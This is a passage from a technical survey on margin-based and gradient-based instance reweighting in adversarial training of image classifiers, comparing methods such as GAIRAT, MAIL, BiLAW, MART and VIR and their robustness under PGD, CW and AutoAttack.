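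A single image shows that such mistakes occur but not how often. The better attack does not solve the problem, because its steps vary in length and the number of steps is therefore hard to interpret. Comparing κ with a margin based on the model's outputs gives more general evidence. Images with κ = 7 and κ = 9 had similar margins on average, and the margins varied widely among images with the same κ.

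### Margins in the model's outputs

The simplest output margin is the logit margin:

$$m(x,y)=z_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y} z_j(x)$$

This is the CW loss with its sign reversed, so it is negative when the model is wrong. Unlike d and κ, it also ranks misclassified examples by how wrong they are. It takes one forward pass to compute.

The logit margin is not a distance, however. In a linear classifier with two classes, the smallest pixel budget that changes the prediction of a correctly classified input is

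$$d_\infty=\frac{m}{\|w_y-w_j\|_1}$$

where $w_y$ and $w_j$ are the weights of the labelled and the other class, and the denominator is the sum of the absolute differences between them. If m = 1 and that sum is 50, the distance is about 5/255, which is within the usual budget of 8/255. If the sum is 25, the distance is about 10/255 and no attack within the budget can succeed. In a deep network, the slope that plays the role of the denominator changes from image to image, so two images with the same logit margin can be at quite different distances from the boundary.

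*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) uses the logit margin to choose each example's loss. Its histograms of logit margins on CIFAR-10 show that the training images fall roughly into an easy and a difficult group. Existing weighting methods reduced the margins of the easy group. The paper instead keeps cross-entropy for easy examples and, for difficult ones, uses a loss designed to increase their logit margins more than weighted cross-entropy does.

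MAIL, short for margin-aware instance reweighting learning, uses the probability margin:

$$\mathrm{PM}(x,y)=p_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}p_j(x)$$

Wang and colleagues prefer probabilities because logits for different classes may have different scales, whereas probabilities always lie between 0 and 1. In their comparison, the probability margin gave somewhat higher robust accuracy than the logit margin. But probabilities compress large differences, as these examples with class 1 as the label illustrate:

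| Logits | Logit margin | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 20, 10, 0 | 10 | 0.9999 |

If the three rows come from the same network with its logits multiplied by 1, 2 and 10, the boundary doesn't move, so the input-space distance stays the same while both output margins change.

MAIL can compute the margin in three ways, where δ is the perturbation at the end of the attack and δ′ the perturbation after κ steps:

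$$\mathrm{PM}^{\mathrm{nat}}=\mathrm{PM}(x,y),\qquad \mathrm{PM}^{\mathrm{adv}}=\mathrm{PM}(x+\delta,y),\qquad \mathrm{PM}^{\mathrm{dif}}=p_y(x)-p_y(x+\delta')$$

The first score uses the original input and needs no attack. The second, $\mathrm{PM}^{\mathrm{adv}}$, uses the perturbed input and shows whether the attack succeeded and by how much. The third, $\mathrm{PM}^{\mathrm{dif}}$, is the fall in the labelled class's probability on the way to the boundary, and Wang and colleagues intend it as a continuous counterpart of κ. They describe all three as independent of the attack's path, but this is doubtful for $\mathrm{PM}^{\mathrm{dif}}$, which needs κ to determine where to stop. $\mathrm{PM}^{\mathrm{dif}}$ can also be misleading for images far from the boundary. If ten steps lower the labelled probability only from 0.99 to 0.97, the score is 0.02, which wrongly suggests that the image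 is close to the boundary. Wang and colleagues mainly tested the other two scores and chose $\mathrm{PM}^{\mathrm{adv}}$ for their main experiments.

$\mathrm{PM}^{\mathrm{adv}}$ depends on the point the attack reaches, but not on the route it takes there. On the image where PGD stalled, $\mathrm{PM}^{\mathrm{adv}}$ would also have been positive and missed the possible error, but it could have been small and so given the image more weight than κ = 50 did. Only $\mathrm{PM}^{\mathrm{nat}}$ avoids the problem completely, but it contains no information about what an attack can do.

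### From probability margin to weight

MAIL turns the margin into a weight with a sigmoid function, then rescales the weights to average one over a batch of M examples:

$$w_i=\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(-\gamma(\mathrm{PM}_i-\beta)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma(\mathrm{PM}_i-\beta)}},\qquad \omega_i=\frac{M\,w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The parameter β is the margin at which the raw weight equals one half, so raising it gives more examples a large weight. The parameter γ controls how sharply the weight falls around that point, and γ = 0 gives equal weights. Wang and colleagues set γ = 10 and β = −0.5 for plain adversarial training, but γ = 2 and β = 0 for TRADES. These settings produce very different weights:

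| Probability margin | Raw weight, γ = 10, β = −0.5 | Raw weight, γ = 2, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000008 | 0.14 |

With the first setting, MAIL gives an example exactly on the boundary less than a hundredth of the weight of one that the model confidently misclassifies under attack, although papers on margin weighting usually describe it as emphasising examples near the boundary. With the second setting, the largest weight in the table is only about six times the smallest.

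MAIL begins with a burn-in period of 74 epochs, in which every $\omega_i$ is one and the model undergoes plain adversarial training. The weights start to vary at epoch 75, when the learning rate first drops. Wang and colleagues argue that early margins come from a poorly trained model, and that weights based on them could reinforce its mistakes.

They also replaced the sigmoid with a step function that gives a weight of 0.2 or 0.8, depending on which side of β the margin falls. With TRADES, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.30%, compared with 50.60% for the sigmoid. This weakens the first objection to κ, since a weight with only two values did almost as well as a continuous one. An unreliable ordering of the examples, or extremely unequal weights, may do more harm than a coarse scale.

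MAIL and GAIRAT also weight different parts of TRADES. MAIL weights the penalty for predictions that change under attack, whereas GAIRAT weights the ordinary loss at the original input. A comparison of the two TRADES versions therefore reflects this difference as well as the difference in margins.

### Learning the weight function

GAIRAT and MAIL both fix the shape of the weight function in advance. Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022), in *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, learn it during training instead. Their method, BiLAW (bilevel learnable adversarial reweighting), also replaces the single margin with one for each class:

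$$\Delta_j(x,y)=p_y(x)-p_j(x),\qquad j=1,\dots,C$$

For the logits 2, 1 and 0 with class 2 as the label, this multi-class margin is (−0.42, 0, 0.15). The negative entry means that the model gives class 1 a higher probability than the labelled class, whose own entry is zero. The ordinary probability margin is only the first entry, −0.42.

The extra entries matter because an attack does not always produce the class with the smallest margin. Holtz and colleagues compared the order of the logits on original CIFAR-10 images with the predictions after a PGD attack. Many attacks led to a class other than the one with the smallest margin, and this happened more often in networks with stronger adversarial training. Knowing the labelled class also lets the weights differ between classes, some of which are much easier to attack than others.

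A small network with one hidden layer of 128 units maps Δ to a weight between 0 and 1, and BiLAW rescales the weights within each batch. To train this network, it uses 1,000 images held out from the training set. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Take a trial step with the classifier, using the current weights: $\tilde\theta=\theta-\eta\sum_j w_j g_j$, where $g_j$ is the parameter gradient of training example j at its perturbed input.
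2. Measure the robust loss of the trial classifier on the held-out images, and update the weighting network to reduce that loss.
3. Go back to the original θ and take the real step with the new weights.

The second step works because the held-out loss depends on the weights through the trial step:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{val}}(\tilde\theta)}{\partial w_j}=-\eta\,\bar g_{\mathrm{val}}^{\top}g_j$$

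Here $\bar g_{\mathrm{val}}$ is the average gradient on the held-out images. The weighting network learns to raise the weight of examples whose gradients align with this average and to lower the weight of those whose gradients oppose it. BiLAW therefore combines the two approaches, because it computes each weight from the margin but uses gradient alignment to learn the function that does so.

Holtz and colleagues also tried setting each weight directly from this alignment, without a weighting network. On their larger CIFAR-10 network, this version reached 42.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 51.4% for BiLAW. One likely reason is that the alignment of a single example with a small held-out batch is noisy, while the weighting network has to give similar weights to examples with similar margins.

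It is less clear that the margin is the best quantity to base the weights on. Accuracy against PGD was 57.4% with the multi-class margin, 56.9% with the loss on the perturbed input, and 54.6% with the single probability margin. The loss, a single number that training already computes, therefore gave most of the multi-class margin's improvement over the single margin.

The learned weights correlated positively with those of MAIL and GAIRAT, and were larger for birds and cats than for ships and cars. Training was slow, taking 104 hours with PGD throughout and about 40 hours when a one-step attack replaced PGD in the weighting network's updates. A weighting network trained alongside a small classifier also worked reasonably well, without further updates, on a larger one, which reached 56.2% accuracy against PGD. This suggests that part of what the weighting network learns is not specific to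 one model.

### Prediction errors and information loss

Two other methods start from the prediction on the original input. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) introduced MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training) in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*. They first trained a network on CIFAR-10 and found the 13% of training images that it misclassified without any attack. They then retrained the network, treating either these images or an equally large set of correctly classified ones differently. Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed sharply reduced robust accuracy, while leaving the correctly classified set unperturbed affected it only slightly. Using a weaker attack on the misclassified images made almost no difference.

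These results may be relevant to MMA training, which leaves misclassified examples unperturbed. They are not conclusive for MMA because it starts perturbing an example as soon as the model classifies it correctly, whereas the experiment kept the same images unperturbed throughout.

MART's loss for one example, with x′ as the perturbed input, is

$$-\log p_y(x')-\log\Big(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(x')\Big)+c\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

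The first term is the cross-entropy. The second penalises confidence in the strongest wrong class, which pushes the margin up. The third uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_k p_k(x)\log\big(p_k(x)/p_k(x')\big)$, which is zero if the attack leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged and grows as they move apart. The constant c sets its strength. Only this third term's weight depends on the example. An original image with a labelled-class probability of 0.9 gets a factor of 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.1 gets 0.9. MART therefore penalises unstable predictions more on images with a low labelled-class probability, without reducing the weight of the cross-entropy on easy ones.

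Vulnerability-aware instance reweighting (VIR) weights the whole adversarial loss. Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, were concerned that adversarial training harms some classes much more than others. They cite a comparison in which an ordinary network recognised about 89% of cats and 96% of ships, while an adversarially trained one recognised about 17% and 59% under attack. Their weight combines the model's confidence in the label with the change that the attack causes:

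$$w=a\,e^{-r\,p_y(x)}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)+b$$

The exponential is large when the model gives the labelled class a low probability on the original image. The KL divergence represents the information the example loses under attack. No gradient passes through this term, so training does not reduce it through the weight. The constant b sets a minimum weight. For plain adversarial training, Fakorede and colleagues use a = 7, r = 10 and b = 0.007, and apply the weights from epoch 76 of 115.

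An example needs both low confidence and a large change in prediction to get a high weight, because the formula multiplies the two. With a labelled-class probability of 0.1 and a divergence of 0.5, the weight is 1.29. If the attack barely changes the prediction and the divergence is 0.01, the weight is only 0.03, although the model is just as wrong about the original image. GAIRAT would give both images its maximum weight, because κ is zero for each. An image with a labelled-class probability of 0.9 and a divergence of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.007, nearly all of it from b.

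For TRADES, Fakorede and colleagues use a = 8, r = 3 and b = 1.6, so the same three images get weights of about 4.6, 1.7 and 1.9. Their algorithm does not rescale the weights to average one, so in both versions the weights change the overall size of the updates as well as the relative influence of each example.

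## Where the two scores agree and where they rank examples differently

With two classes, an example's logit margin determines the size of its error, so both scores put examples in the same order. The orders can differ when examples have features of different lengths or when there are more than two classes. Even when the orders agree, two weighting methods can emphasise very different examples, because each uses its own function to turn the score into a weight.

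### Two classes

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss depends on the logits only through the margin m, the labelled class's logit minus the other one:

$$\ell=\log(1+e^{-m}),\qquad \frac{d\ell}{dm}=-\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}=-\sigma(-m)$$

The gradient factor σ(−m), where σ is the logistic function and m is the margin, falls steadily as the margin grows, from almost 1 for a confident error to 0.5 at the boundary and almost 0 for a confident correct prediction. The error vector is (−σ(−m), σ(−m)), so its length is √2 σ(−m), and the probability margin is 1 − 2σ(−m). If a method computes all these quantities at the same input, sorting the examples from hardest to easiest by any of them gives the same order.

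The parameter gradient also contains a second part. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta \ell=-\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta m$$

For the weights of a linear classifier with a single output, the length of $\nabla_\theta m$ equals the length of the input, so the gradient norm is $\sigma(-m)\|x\|$. An input of length 10 with a margin of 4 has a larger gradient norm (0.18) than an input of length 1 with a margin of 2 (0.12), although the model classifies the longer input more confidently.

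Lee and colleagues use this formula in their theorem that attacks widen the gradient gap between hard and easy examples. They must assume the hard example starts with the longer gradient, because its smaller margin does not guarantee this.

### More than two classes

With three classes, the scores can disagree even if all features have the same length. The margin compares the labelled class with its strongest rival, whereas the error vector includes every class. In this table, the labelled class comes first:

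| Probabilities | Probability margin | Length of error vector | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.735 | 0.92 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0 | 0.707 | 0.69 |

The second example has the smaller margin because it is on the boundary, where the slightest push towards class 2 changes the prediction. The first is a little further from being misclassified, but it produces a larger gradient at the logits because the model assigns 60% of the probability to wrong classes.

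With more classes, a correctly classified example can have a larger error than a misclassified one. Suppose a ten-class model gives the labelled class a probability of 0.2 and splits the rest evenly. The prediction is correct with a margin of 0.11, but the error vector has length 0.84. If the labelled class instead gets 0.45 and one other class gets 0.55, the prediction is wrong, but the error vector has length 0.78.

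Ding and colleagues define a soft margin that makes the relationship exact for any number of classes C:

$$s=z_y-\log\sum_{j\ne y}e^{z_j},\qquad p_y=\sigma(s),\qquad \nabla\ell=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla s$$

The last equation holds for gradients with respect to both the parameters and the input. It has the same form as the two-class formula, with 1 − p_y = σ(−s) as the gradient factor. They also prove that the soft margin is never far from the logit margin:

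$$m-\log(C-1)\;\le\; s\;\le\; m$$

If the logit margins of two examples differ by more than 2.2 with ten classes, or 4.6 with a hundred, the example with the smaller margin must also have the larger gradient factor. When the margins are closer, the two scores can rank the examples differently. For instance, with ten classes and a logit margin of zero, the gradient factor can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9.

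Ding and colleagues introduced the soft margin because the gradient of the ordinary logit margin jumps whenever the highest-scoring wrong class changes, which made training unstable. Their MMA method therefore searches for the point where the soft margin is zero. At that point p_y is one half, so the gradient factor is also one half for every perturbed example. Training at the boundary removes the extra weight that cross-entropy usually gives hard examples. A positive soft margin is also a stricter condition than correct classification. The example in the first row of the table has a soft margin of −0.41, so the search treats it as already across the boundary even though the model classifies it correctly.

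### Weights that peak at the boundary and weights that keep rising

The table below compares three rules on four examples from a two-class problem. The second column of numbers is the gradient factor. The inverse margin is the rule Ye and colleagues use to choose which examples to attack, without the small constant they add to avoid dividing by zero. The last column is MAIL's weight for plain adversarial training, with γ = 10 and β = −0.5, before rescaling.

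| Example | Logit margin m | Gradient factor σ(−m) | Inverse margin 1/\|m\| | MAIL weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4 | 0.018 | 0.25 | 0.0000004 |
| Near the boundary | 0.1 | 0.475 | 10 | 0.004 |
| Misclassified | −1 | 0.731 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Probably mislabelled | −5 | 0.993 | 0.2 | 0.99 |

The inverse margin peaks at the boundary and falls on both sides, so the probably mislabelled example gets even less weight than the safe one. MAIL also starts from a margin, but its weight keeps rising as the prediction gets worse. Unlike the inverse margin, it ranks the four examples in the same order as the gradient factor. Whether a weight peaks at the boundary or keeps rising can therefore matter more than whether the score is a margin or a gradient.

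GAIRAT's weight has a third shape, which rises towards the decision boundary and stays flat beyond it, because every example that the model misclassifies without an attack has κ = 0. If the margins in the table are for the original inputs, the last two examples get the same weight.

The minus sign in MAIL's formula, $\mathrm{sigmoid}(-\gamma(\mathrm{PM}-\beta))$, appears to be right. Wang and colleagues state that misclassified examples should get the largest weights, and all three algorithms in their appendix have the minus sign. The training commands they published with their code also use the paper's slope of 10 and bias of −0.5. Without the minus sign, MAIL's emphasis would be reversed, and the safe example would get a weight of almost 1 and the probably mislabelled one less than 0.01.

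The exception is an alternative weight that they tested with TRADES, $\max(0,\gamma(\mathrm{PM}-\beta))$, which grows with the margin. The formula may be a misprint, but it fits their explanation of the result, which is that this weight ignores all examples with margins below β. Training with this weight reached 43.40% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.60% for the sigmoid. If the formula is correct, the experiment emphasized easy examples instead of hard ones, and ignoring the hard examples in the TRADES penalty lowered robust accuracy by about seven percentage points.

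The settings can also bring a margin weight very close to the gradient factor. With MAIL's settings for TRADES, γ = 2 and β = 0, the four weights are 0.13, 0.48, 0.72 and 0.88. Near the boundary, the probability margin PM is about m/2, so σ(−2 PM) is approximately σ(−m). MART's factor of 1 − p_y is exactly the gradient factor at the original input. However, both methods apply the weight to a penalty for predictions that change under attack, not to the cross-entropy.

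### A weight multiplies the gradient that is already there

When a method weights the cross-entropy and treats the weight ω as a constant during backpropagation, the two-class gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta(\omega\,\ell)=-\,\omega\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta m$$

Margin weighting under cross-entropy therefore always uses both scores, since the weight comes from the margin and the factor σ(−m) from the loss. If $\nabla_\theta m$ has the same length for all four examples, their shares of the total gradient length are:

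| Logit margin | Equal weights | Inverse margin | MAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 21.4% | 83.6% | 0.2% |
| −1 | 33.0% | 12.9% | 23.1% |
| −5 | 44.8% | 3.5% | 76.7% |

Even with equal weights, the probably mislabelled example has the largest share of the emphasis. MAIL increases that share, while the inverse margin moves most of the emphasis to the example near the boundary. The inverse margin is symmetric, so examples with margins of 1 and −1 get equal weights. The product of weight and gradient factor is still larger for the misclassified example, because its gradient factor is 2.7 times that of the correctly classified one.

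The weight function most influences misclassified examples. For correct predictions, the gradient factor shrinks roughly like $e^{-m}$, so cross-entropy already reduces the influence of each safe example. For errors, this factor levels off near 1, so the weight determines how much a confident error counts relative to a mild one. Safe examples can still matter when there are many of them. About 55 examples with a margin of 4 have the same total gradient factor as one with a margin of −5, which is why methods such as GAIRAT reduce the weight of safe examples further.

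Weighting the loss by the gradient norm would count the gradient factor twice. With equal feature lengths, each example's contribution would be proportional to $\sigma(-m)^2$, and the probably mislabelled example's share would rise from 45% to 56%. Corrected sampling by gradient norm avoids this because it divides by the sampling probability.

The choice of loss is itself a choice of weights. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2019), in *Derivative Manipulation for General Example Weighting*, compared four losses as functions of the labelled class's probability p. Their gradients with respect to the logits all point in the same direction, so the losses differ only in the gradient's size, which they measure by adding up the absolute values of its entries:

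| Loss | Size of gradient | Largest at |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2(1 − p) | p = 0 |
| Squared error, (1 − p)² | 4p(1 − p)² | p = 1/3 |
| Absolute error, 1 − p | 2p(1 − p) | p = 1/2 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q | 2p^q(1 − p) | p = q/(q + 1) |

Cross-entropy gives an example more weight the worse its prediction is, whereas absolute error gives most weight to doubtful examples and almost none to confident errors. This difference had a large effect in ordinary training on CIFAR-100 with correct labels, where test accuracy was 70.0% with cross-entropy, 63.6% with generalised cross-entropy, 28.0% with squared error and only 8.2% with absolute error. Much of absolute error's failure probably comes from the start of training, when the network gives each of the 100 classes a probability of about 0.01 and every example therefore looks like a confident error. At that probability,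 the gradient of absolute error is a hundredth the size of cross-entropy's. Wang, Hua and colleagues found that as they corrupted more labels, training worked best with the peak weight on easier examples.

The same risk applies to weights that peak at the boundary. Like GAIRAT and MAIL, Ye and colleagues' method starts with a burn-in period. For the first two epochs, it randomly chooses which examples to attack. Their alternative, gradient matching, scores examples by how closely their gradients align with the batch average, so it ignores the gradient factor. A confidently misclassified example and a safe one can therefore get the same score if their gradients point in the same direction.

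### From logit margin to distance

The distance formula for a linear classifier extends approximately to deep networks. If an attacker adds δ to the input, the margin becomes approximately

$$m(x+\delta)\approx m(x)+\delta^{\top}\nabla_x m(x)$$

Suppose that no pixel may change by more than r. The attacker lowers the margin fastest by moving every pixel by r against the sign of its gradient, which reduces the margin by $r\|\nabla_x m\|_1$, where the norm is the sum of absolute values. The margin reaches zero at the distance

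$$\hat d_\infty(x)=\frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1}$$

The denominator is the slope of the margin. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) derives this formula for other ways of measuring perturbations too. The denominator is the gradient's Euclidean length if the attack limits the Euclidean length of δ, and the gradient's largest absolute entry if the attack limits the sum of the absolute changes. The formula is exact for a linear classifier.

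With several classes, the calculation has to cover each incorrect class separately, because the one with the highest logit may not have the nearest boundary. If the labelled logit leads one class by 1 with a slope of 50, the estimated distance is 5.1/255. If it leads another by 2 with a slope of 200, the estimated distance is 2.6/255, so the second class is easier to reach even though its logit is lower.

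*Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) keeps the sign of the margin, so misclassified examples have negative distances instead of the zero they get in MMA training. The paper also measures distances at hidden layers. These need normalising because rescaling a network's layers can change the distances without changing any prediction. At the input, multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change the estimated distance, because the constant cancels.

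The following two-class examples show why neither the margin nor the gradient alone gives the distance. The attack has a budget of 8/255, and the values in the last two columns are calculated under the linear approximation.

| Example | Logit margin | Slope of margin | Estimated distance | Input-gradient norm of loss | Margin after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 200 | 5.1/255 | 3.6 | −2.27 |
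| Q | 1 | 20 | 12.8/255 | 5.4 | 0.37 |
| R | 0.5 | 20 | 6.4/255 | 7.6 | −0.13 |

P has the largest margin but is the closest to the boundary. Q and R have the same slope, but Q is twice as far from the boundary as R. The input gradient of the loss doesn't identify P as the closest either, even though an attack follows this gradient. Its norm is σ(−m) times the slope, where m is the margin, and P's large margin makes σ(−m) so small that P appears the least sensitive of the three.

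The margin at the perturbed input is more informative because it combines the original margin and the slope:

$$m(x+\delta)\approx m(x)-\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1=\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1\,\big(\hat d_\infty(x)-\varepsilon\big)$$

The sign of the margin at a perturbed input shows whether the boundary is within the budget, although the margin's size still depends on the slope. This supports MAIL's use of margins at perturbed inputs. An attack can also change the order of individual examples, something that averages over groups of images did not establish. Here, the attack raises P's gradient factor from 0.018, the smallest of the three, to 0.91, the largest.

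### How far to trust the linear estimate

A local slope can guarantee robustness only if it doesn't increase elsewhere within the budget. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* uses Lipschitz constants, which cap how quickly each logit can change anywhere in the input space. If $L_y$ is the constant for the labelled class and $L_{\max}$ the largest constant of any class, no attack within the budget can succeed when

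$$m(x)\ge (L_y+L_{\max})\,\varepsilon$$

For a budget of 8/255 and constants of 100, an example needs a logit margin of at least 6.3 for the bound to guarantee that no attack succeeds. With constants of 10, a margin of 0.63 is enough. An attack may still fail when the margin is smaller, because the bound assumes that both logits change as fast as possible in the worst directions.

Lipschitz constants are hard to compute for deep networks, so the paper compares trained models using the norms of the logits' gradients at each input instead. These norms never exceed the true constants, so an example that fails the test with gradient norms would also fail with the true constants. However, passing the test no longer guarantees robustness.

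*Neural Expansion* (2026) gives a bound that includes the error of the linear approximation. Let R be the vector of differences between the true logits at the boundary and their linear predictions. Moving from x in a fixed direction v, the distance t to the boundary satisfies

$$t\;\ge\;\frac{m(x)-\|R\|_1}{|v^{\top}\nabla_x z_y|+|v^{\top}\nabla_x z_i|}$$

where i is the class that ties with the labelled one at the boundary. If the margin is 1 and the linear predictions are off by a total of 0.4, the numerator drops to 0.6. If they are off by 1 or more, the bound provides no information. A large margin with a small slope is therefore good evidence of distance only if the logits are close to linear all the way to the boundary.

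Repeating the approximation reduces this error. *DeepFool* (2015) linearises the classifier, moves towards the estimated boundary, and repeats both steps from the new point until the prediction changes. FAB, an attack in AutoAttack, uses a similar procedure but repeatedly pulls the search back towards the original input. Both need several gradient computations per example, whereas the single estimate needs one for each rival class.

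Researchers disagree about whether the single estimate is good enough to train on. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, call it inaccurate and object that maximising it takes too much computation because it requires second derivatives. Elsayed and colleagues avoided most of that computation by treating the slope as a constant during backpropagation. On MNIST this approximation made little difference to accuracy, and training took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy. The approximation largely answers the objection about computation, but it does not make the estimate more accurate.

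Xu and colleagues instead find the nearest boundary point $\hat x$ and calculate how a parameter update Δθ changes an example's distance:

$$\Delta d\;\approx\;\frac{\nabla_\theta m(\hat x)^{\top}\Delta\theta}{\|\nabla_x m(\hat x)\|_1}$$

The numerator is the change in the logit margin at the boundary point, and dividing by the slope converts it into a distance. If an update raises that margin by 0.1, the boundary moves away by 1.3/255 where the slope is 20 and by 0.13/255 where the slope is 200. The same increase in logit margin can therefore improve robustness by very different amounts.

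The numerator can also be negative, since Δθ comes from the whole batch. Xu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with two partly trained networks, one from ordinary training and one from adversarial training. They applied a single adversarial training update to each and looked at the correctly classified examples in the batch that were within 8/255 of the decision boundary. The boundary moved closer to 28.8% of these examples in the first network and 29.4% in the second. The test covers only one batch per network, but it shows that training on a small-margin example does not ensure that its margin grows.

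DyART gives each correctly classified example within a maximum distance of the decision boundary a loss of $e^{-\alpha d}/\alpha$, where $d$ is the example's distance from the boundary. The slope of this loss with respect to $d$ has size $e^{-\alpha d}$, so the examples nearest the boundary get the most weight. With α = 50, an example at distance 2/255 gets about 3.2 times the weight of one at 8/255.

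## Margin weighting tested against stronger attacks

Margin weighting raises accuracy against PGD, the attack these methods train with, by several percentage points over plain adversarial training. Under AutoAttack that gain disappears, and GAIRAT is far less accurate than plain adversarial training. The main cause appears to be that GAIRAT and MAIL leave small logit margins, which PGD has trouble exploiting because the gradients are of little use to it.

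### Results from the MAIL paper

Wang and colleagues compared eight methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and averaged five runs of each. MAIL-AT applies their weights to plain adversarial training, and MAIL-TRADES applies them to TRADES. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Standard accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 84.86 | 48.91 | 51.61 | 44.90 |
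| GAIRAT | 83.22 | 54.81 | 39.86 | 33.35 |
| MAIL-AT | 84.52 | 55.25 | 48.88 | 44.22 |
| TRADES | 84.00 | 52.66 | 52.30 | 48.10 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 81.84 | 53.68 | 52.89 | 50.60 |

Against PGD, GAIRAT beats plain adversarial training by 5.9 points and MAIL-AT beats it by 6.3. Against AutoAttack, GAIRAT is 11.6 points worse than plain adversarial training and MAIL-AT is 0.7 points worse, though the latter difference is close to the variation between runs.

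Margin weighting improved AutoAttack accuracy only when added to TRADES, where it raised that accuracy by 2.5 points and lowered standard accuracy by 2.2 points. Adding it to MART lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 48.40% to 47.20%. On a larger network, WRN-32-10, MAIL-AT scored 1.4 points below plain adversarial training, and MAIL-TRADES's lead over TRADES shrank to 0.5 points.

TRADES may suit these weights better because MAIL leaves the ordinary loss in TRADES unweighted, so every image stays in training. GAIRAT's TRADES version weights that loss and reached only 44.40%, below unweighted TRADES. MAIL's gentler settings for TRADES could also explain the difference, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

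The results also indicate that PGD's failure on GAIRAT comes much more from its loss than from its step size. GAIRAT's accuracy falls from 54.81% under PGD to 50.95% under AutoAttack's version of PGD, which adjusts its own step size but keeps the cross-entropy loss. It falls to 39.86% under the CW attack, which uses a logit difference instead. On plain adversarial training, by contrast, CW is a weaker attack than PGD.

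### What multiplying the logits reveals

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) exposed the same weakness with a small change to PGD. They multiplied the logits by a constant α before the softmax, but only when computing the attack's loss. The network and its predictions stay the same, so any difference in accuracy comes from the directions the attack takes.

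Hitaj and colleagues retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 with WRN-32-10. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD with α = 10 was 43.89%, compared with a published 53.76% under the ordinary attack, where α = 1. Under PGD+, which uses 40 steps and five random restarts, it was 43.27% instead of 50.32%. The same change made PGD weaker against plain adversarial training, and accuracy rose from 46.73% to 52.61%. The ordinary PGD figures come from the original papers, but Hitaj and colleagues also varied α from 0.01 to 100 themselves. GAIRAT's accuracy was lowest at α = 10, while that of plain adversarial training was lowest at α = 1.

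Running PGD for longer does not reveal the problem, since 200 very small steps barely reduced GAIRAT's accuracy. Hitaj and colleagues did not run AutoAttack. Their result is close to the 45.57% that Wang and colleagues measured with CW on the same type of network.

The gradient that the attack follows helps to explain this similarity:

$$\nabla_x \ell_\alpha=-\alpha\sum_{k\ne y}p_k^{(\alpha)}\,\nabla_x\big(z_y-z_k\big)$$

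Here $p^{(\alpha)}$ is the softmax of the multiplied logits. PGD attacks the labelled class's lead over every wrong class at once, weighting each wrong class by its probability. Suppose a ten-class model gives the labelled class a logit of 0.3, the strongest rival 0.2 and the other eight classes −0.2. The strongest rival gets only 16% of the weight on wrong classes. Multiplying the logits by ten raises its share to 87%, so the attack concentrates on that rival. The CW loss gives it all the weight.

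Hitaj and colleagues attribute the effect to stronger gradients. However, PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so the gradient's length matters only if some entries round to zero. The change in the gradient's direction is a more likely explanation. Croce and Hein described the reverse failure, in which very large logits made the gradient vanish.

### Small margins and small gradients

*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* attributes the weakness to small logit margins. At the end of training on CIFAR-10, the average margin on perturbed training images was 3.66 for plain adversarial training, 0.26 for GAIRAT and 0.03 for MAIL. The weights had shrunk the margins of easy images without enlarging those of hard ones. Plain adversarial training has usually overfitted by this stage, so the difference on test images may be smaller.

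GAIRAT and MAIL also had the smallest input gradients of the cross-entropy loss among the methods in the study. These gradients therefore give PGD little signal for finding adversarial examples, even though a small change in the logits would cause an error.

Small margins and small gradients can occur together because the gradient of the loss is a sum over the wrong classes, whose contributions can cancel. When margins are this small, the labelled class's probability is not close to 1, so the wrong classes have considerable weight in the sum. The gradients of individual logits were larger than the gradient of the loss, which suggests that these contributions largely cancel. An attack on a single rival class avoids this cancellation.

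Results from attacks that don't use gradients support this diagnosis. SPSA uses the model's outputs at nearby points to estimate which way to change the input, and it is normally weaker than PGD. Plain adversarial training kept 56.8% accuracy against SPSA and 52.5% against 100-step PGD, while GAIRAT kept 47.4% against SPSA and 62.0% against PGD. This reversal is a standard sign of obfuscated gradients, which make a model look robust by misleading gradient-based attacks. Wang and colleagues suspected the same problem in GAIRAT.

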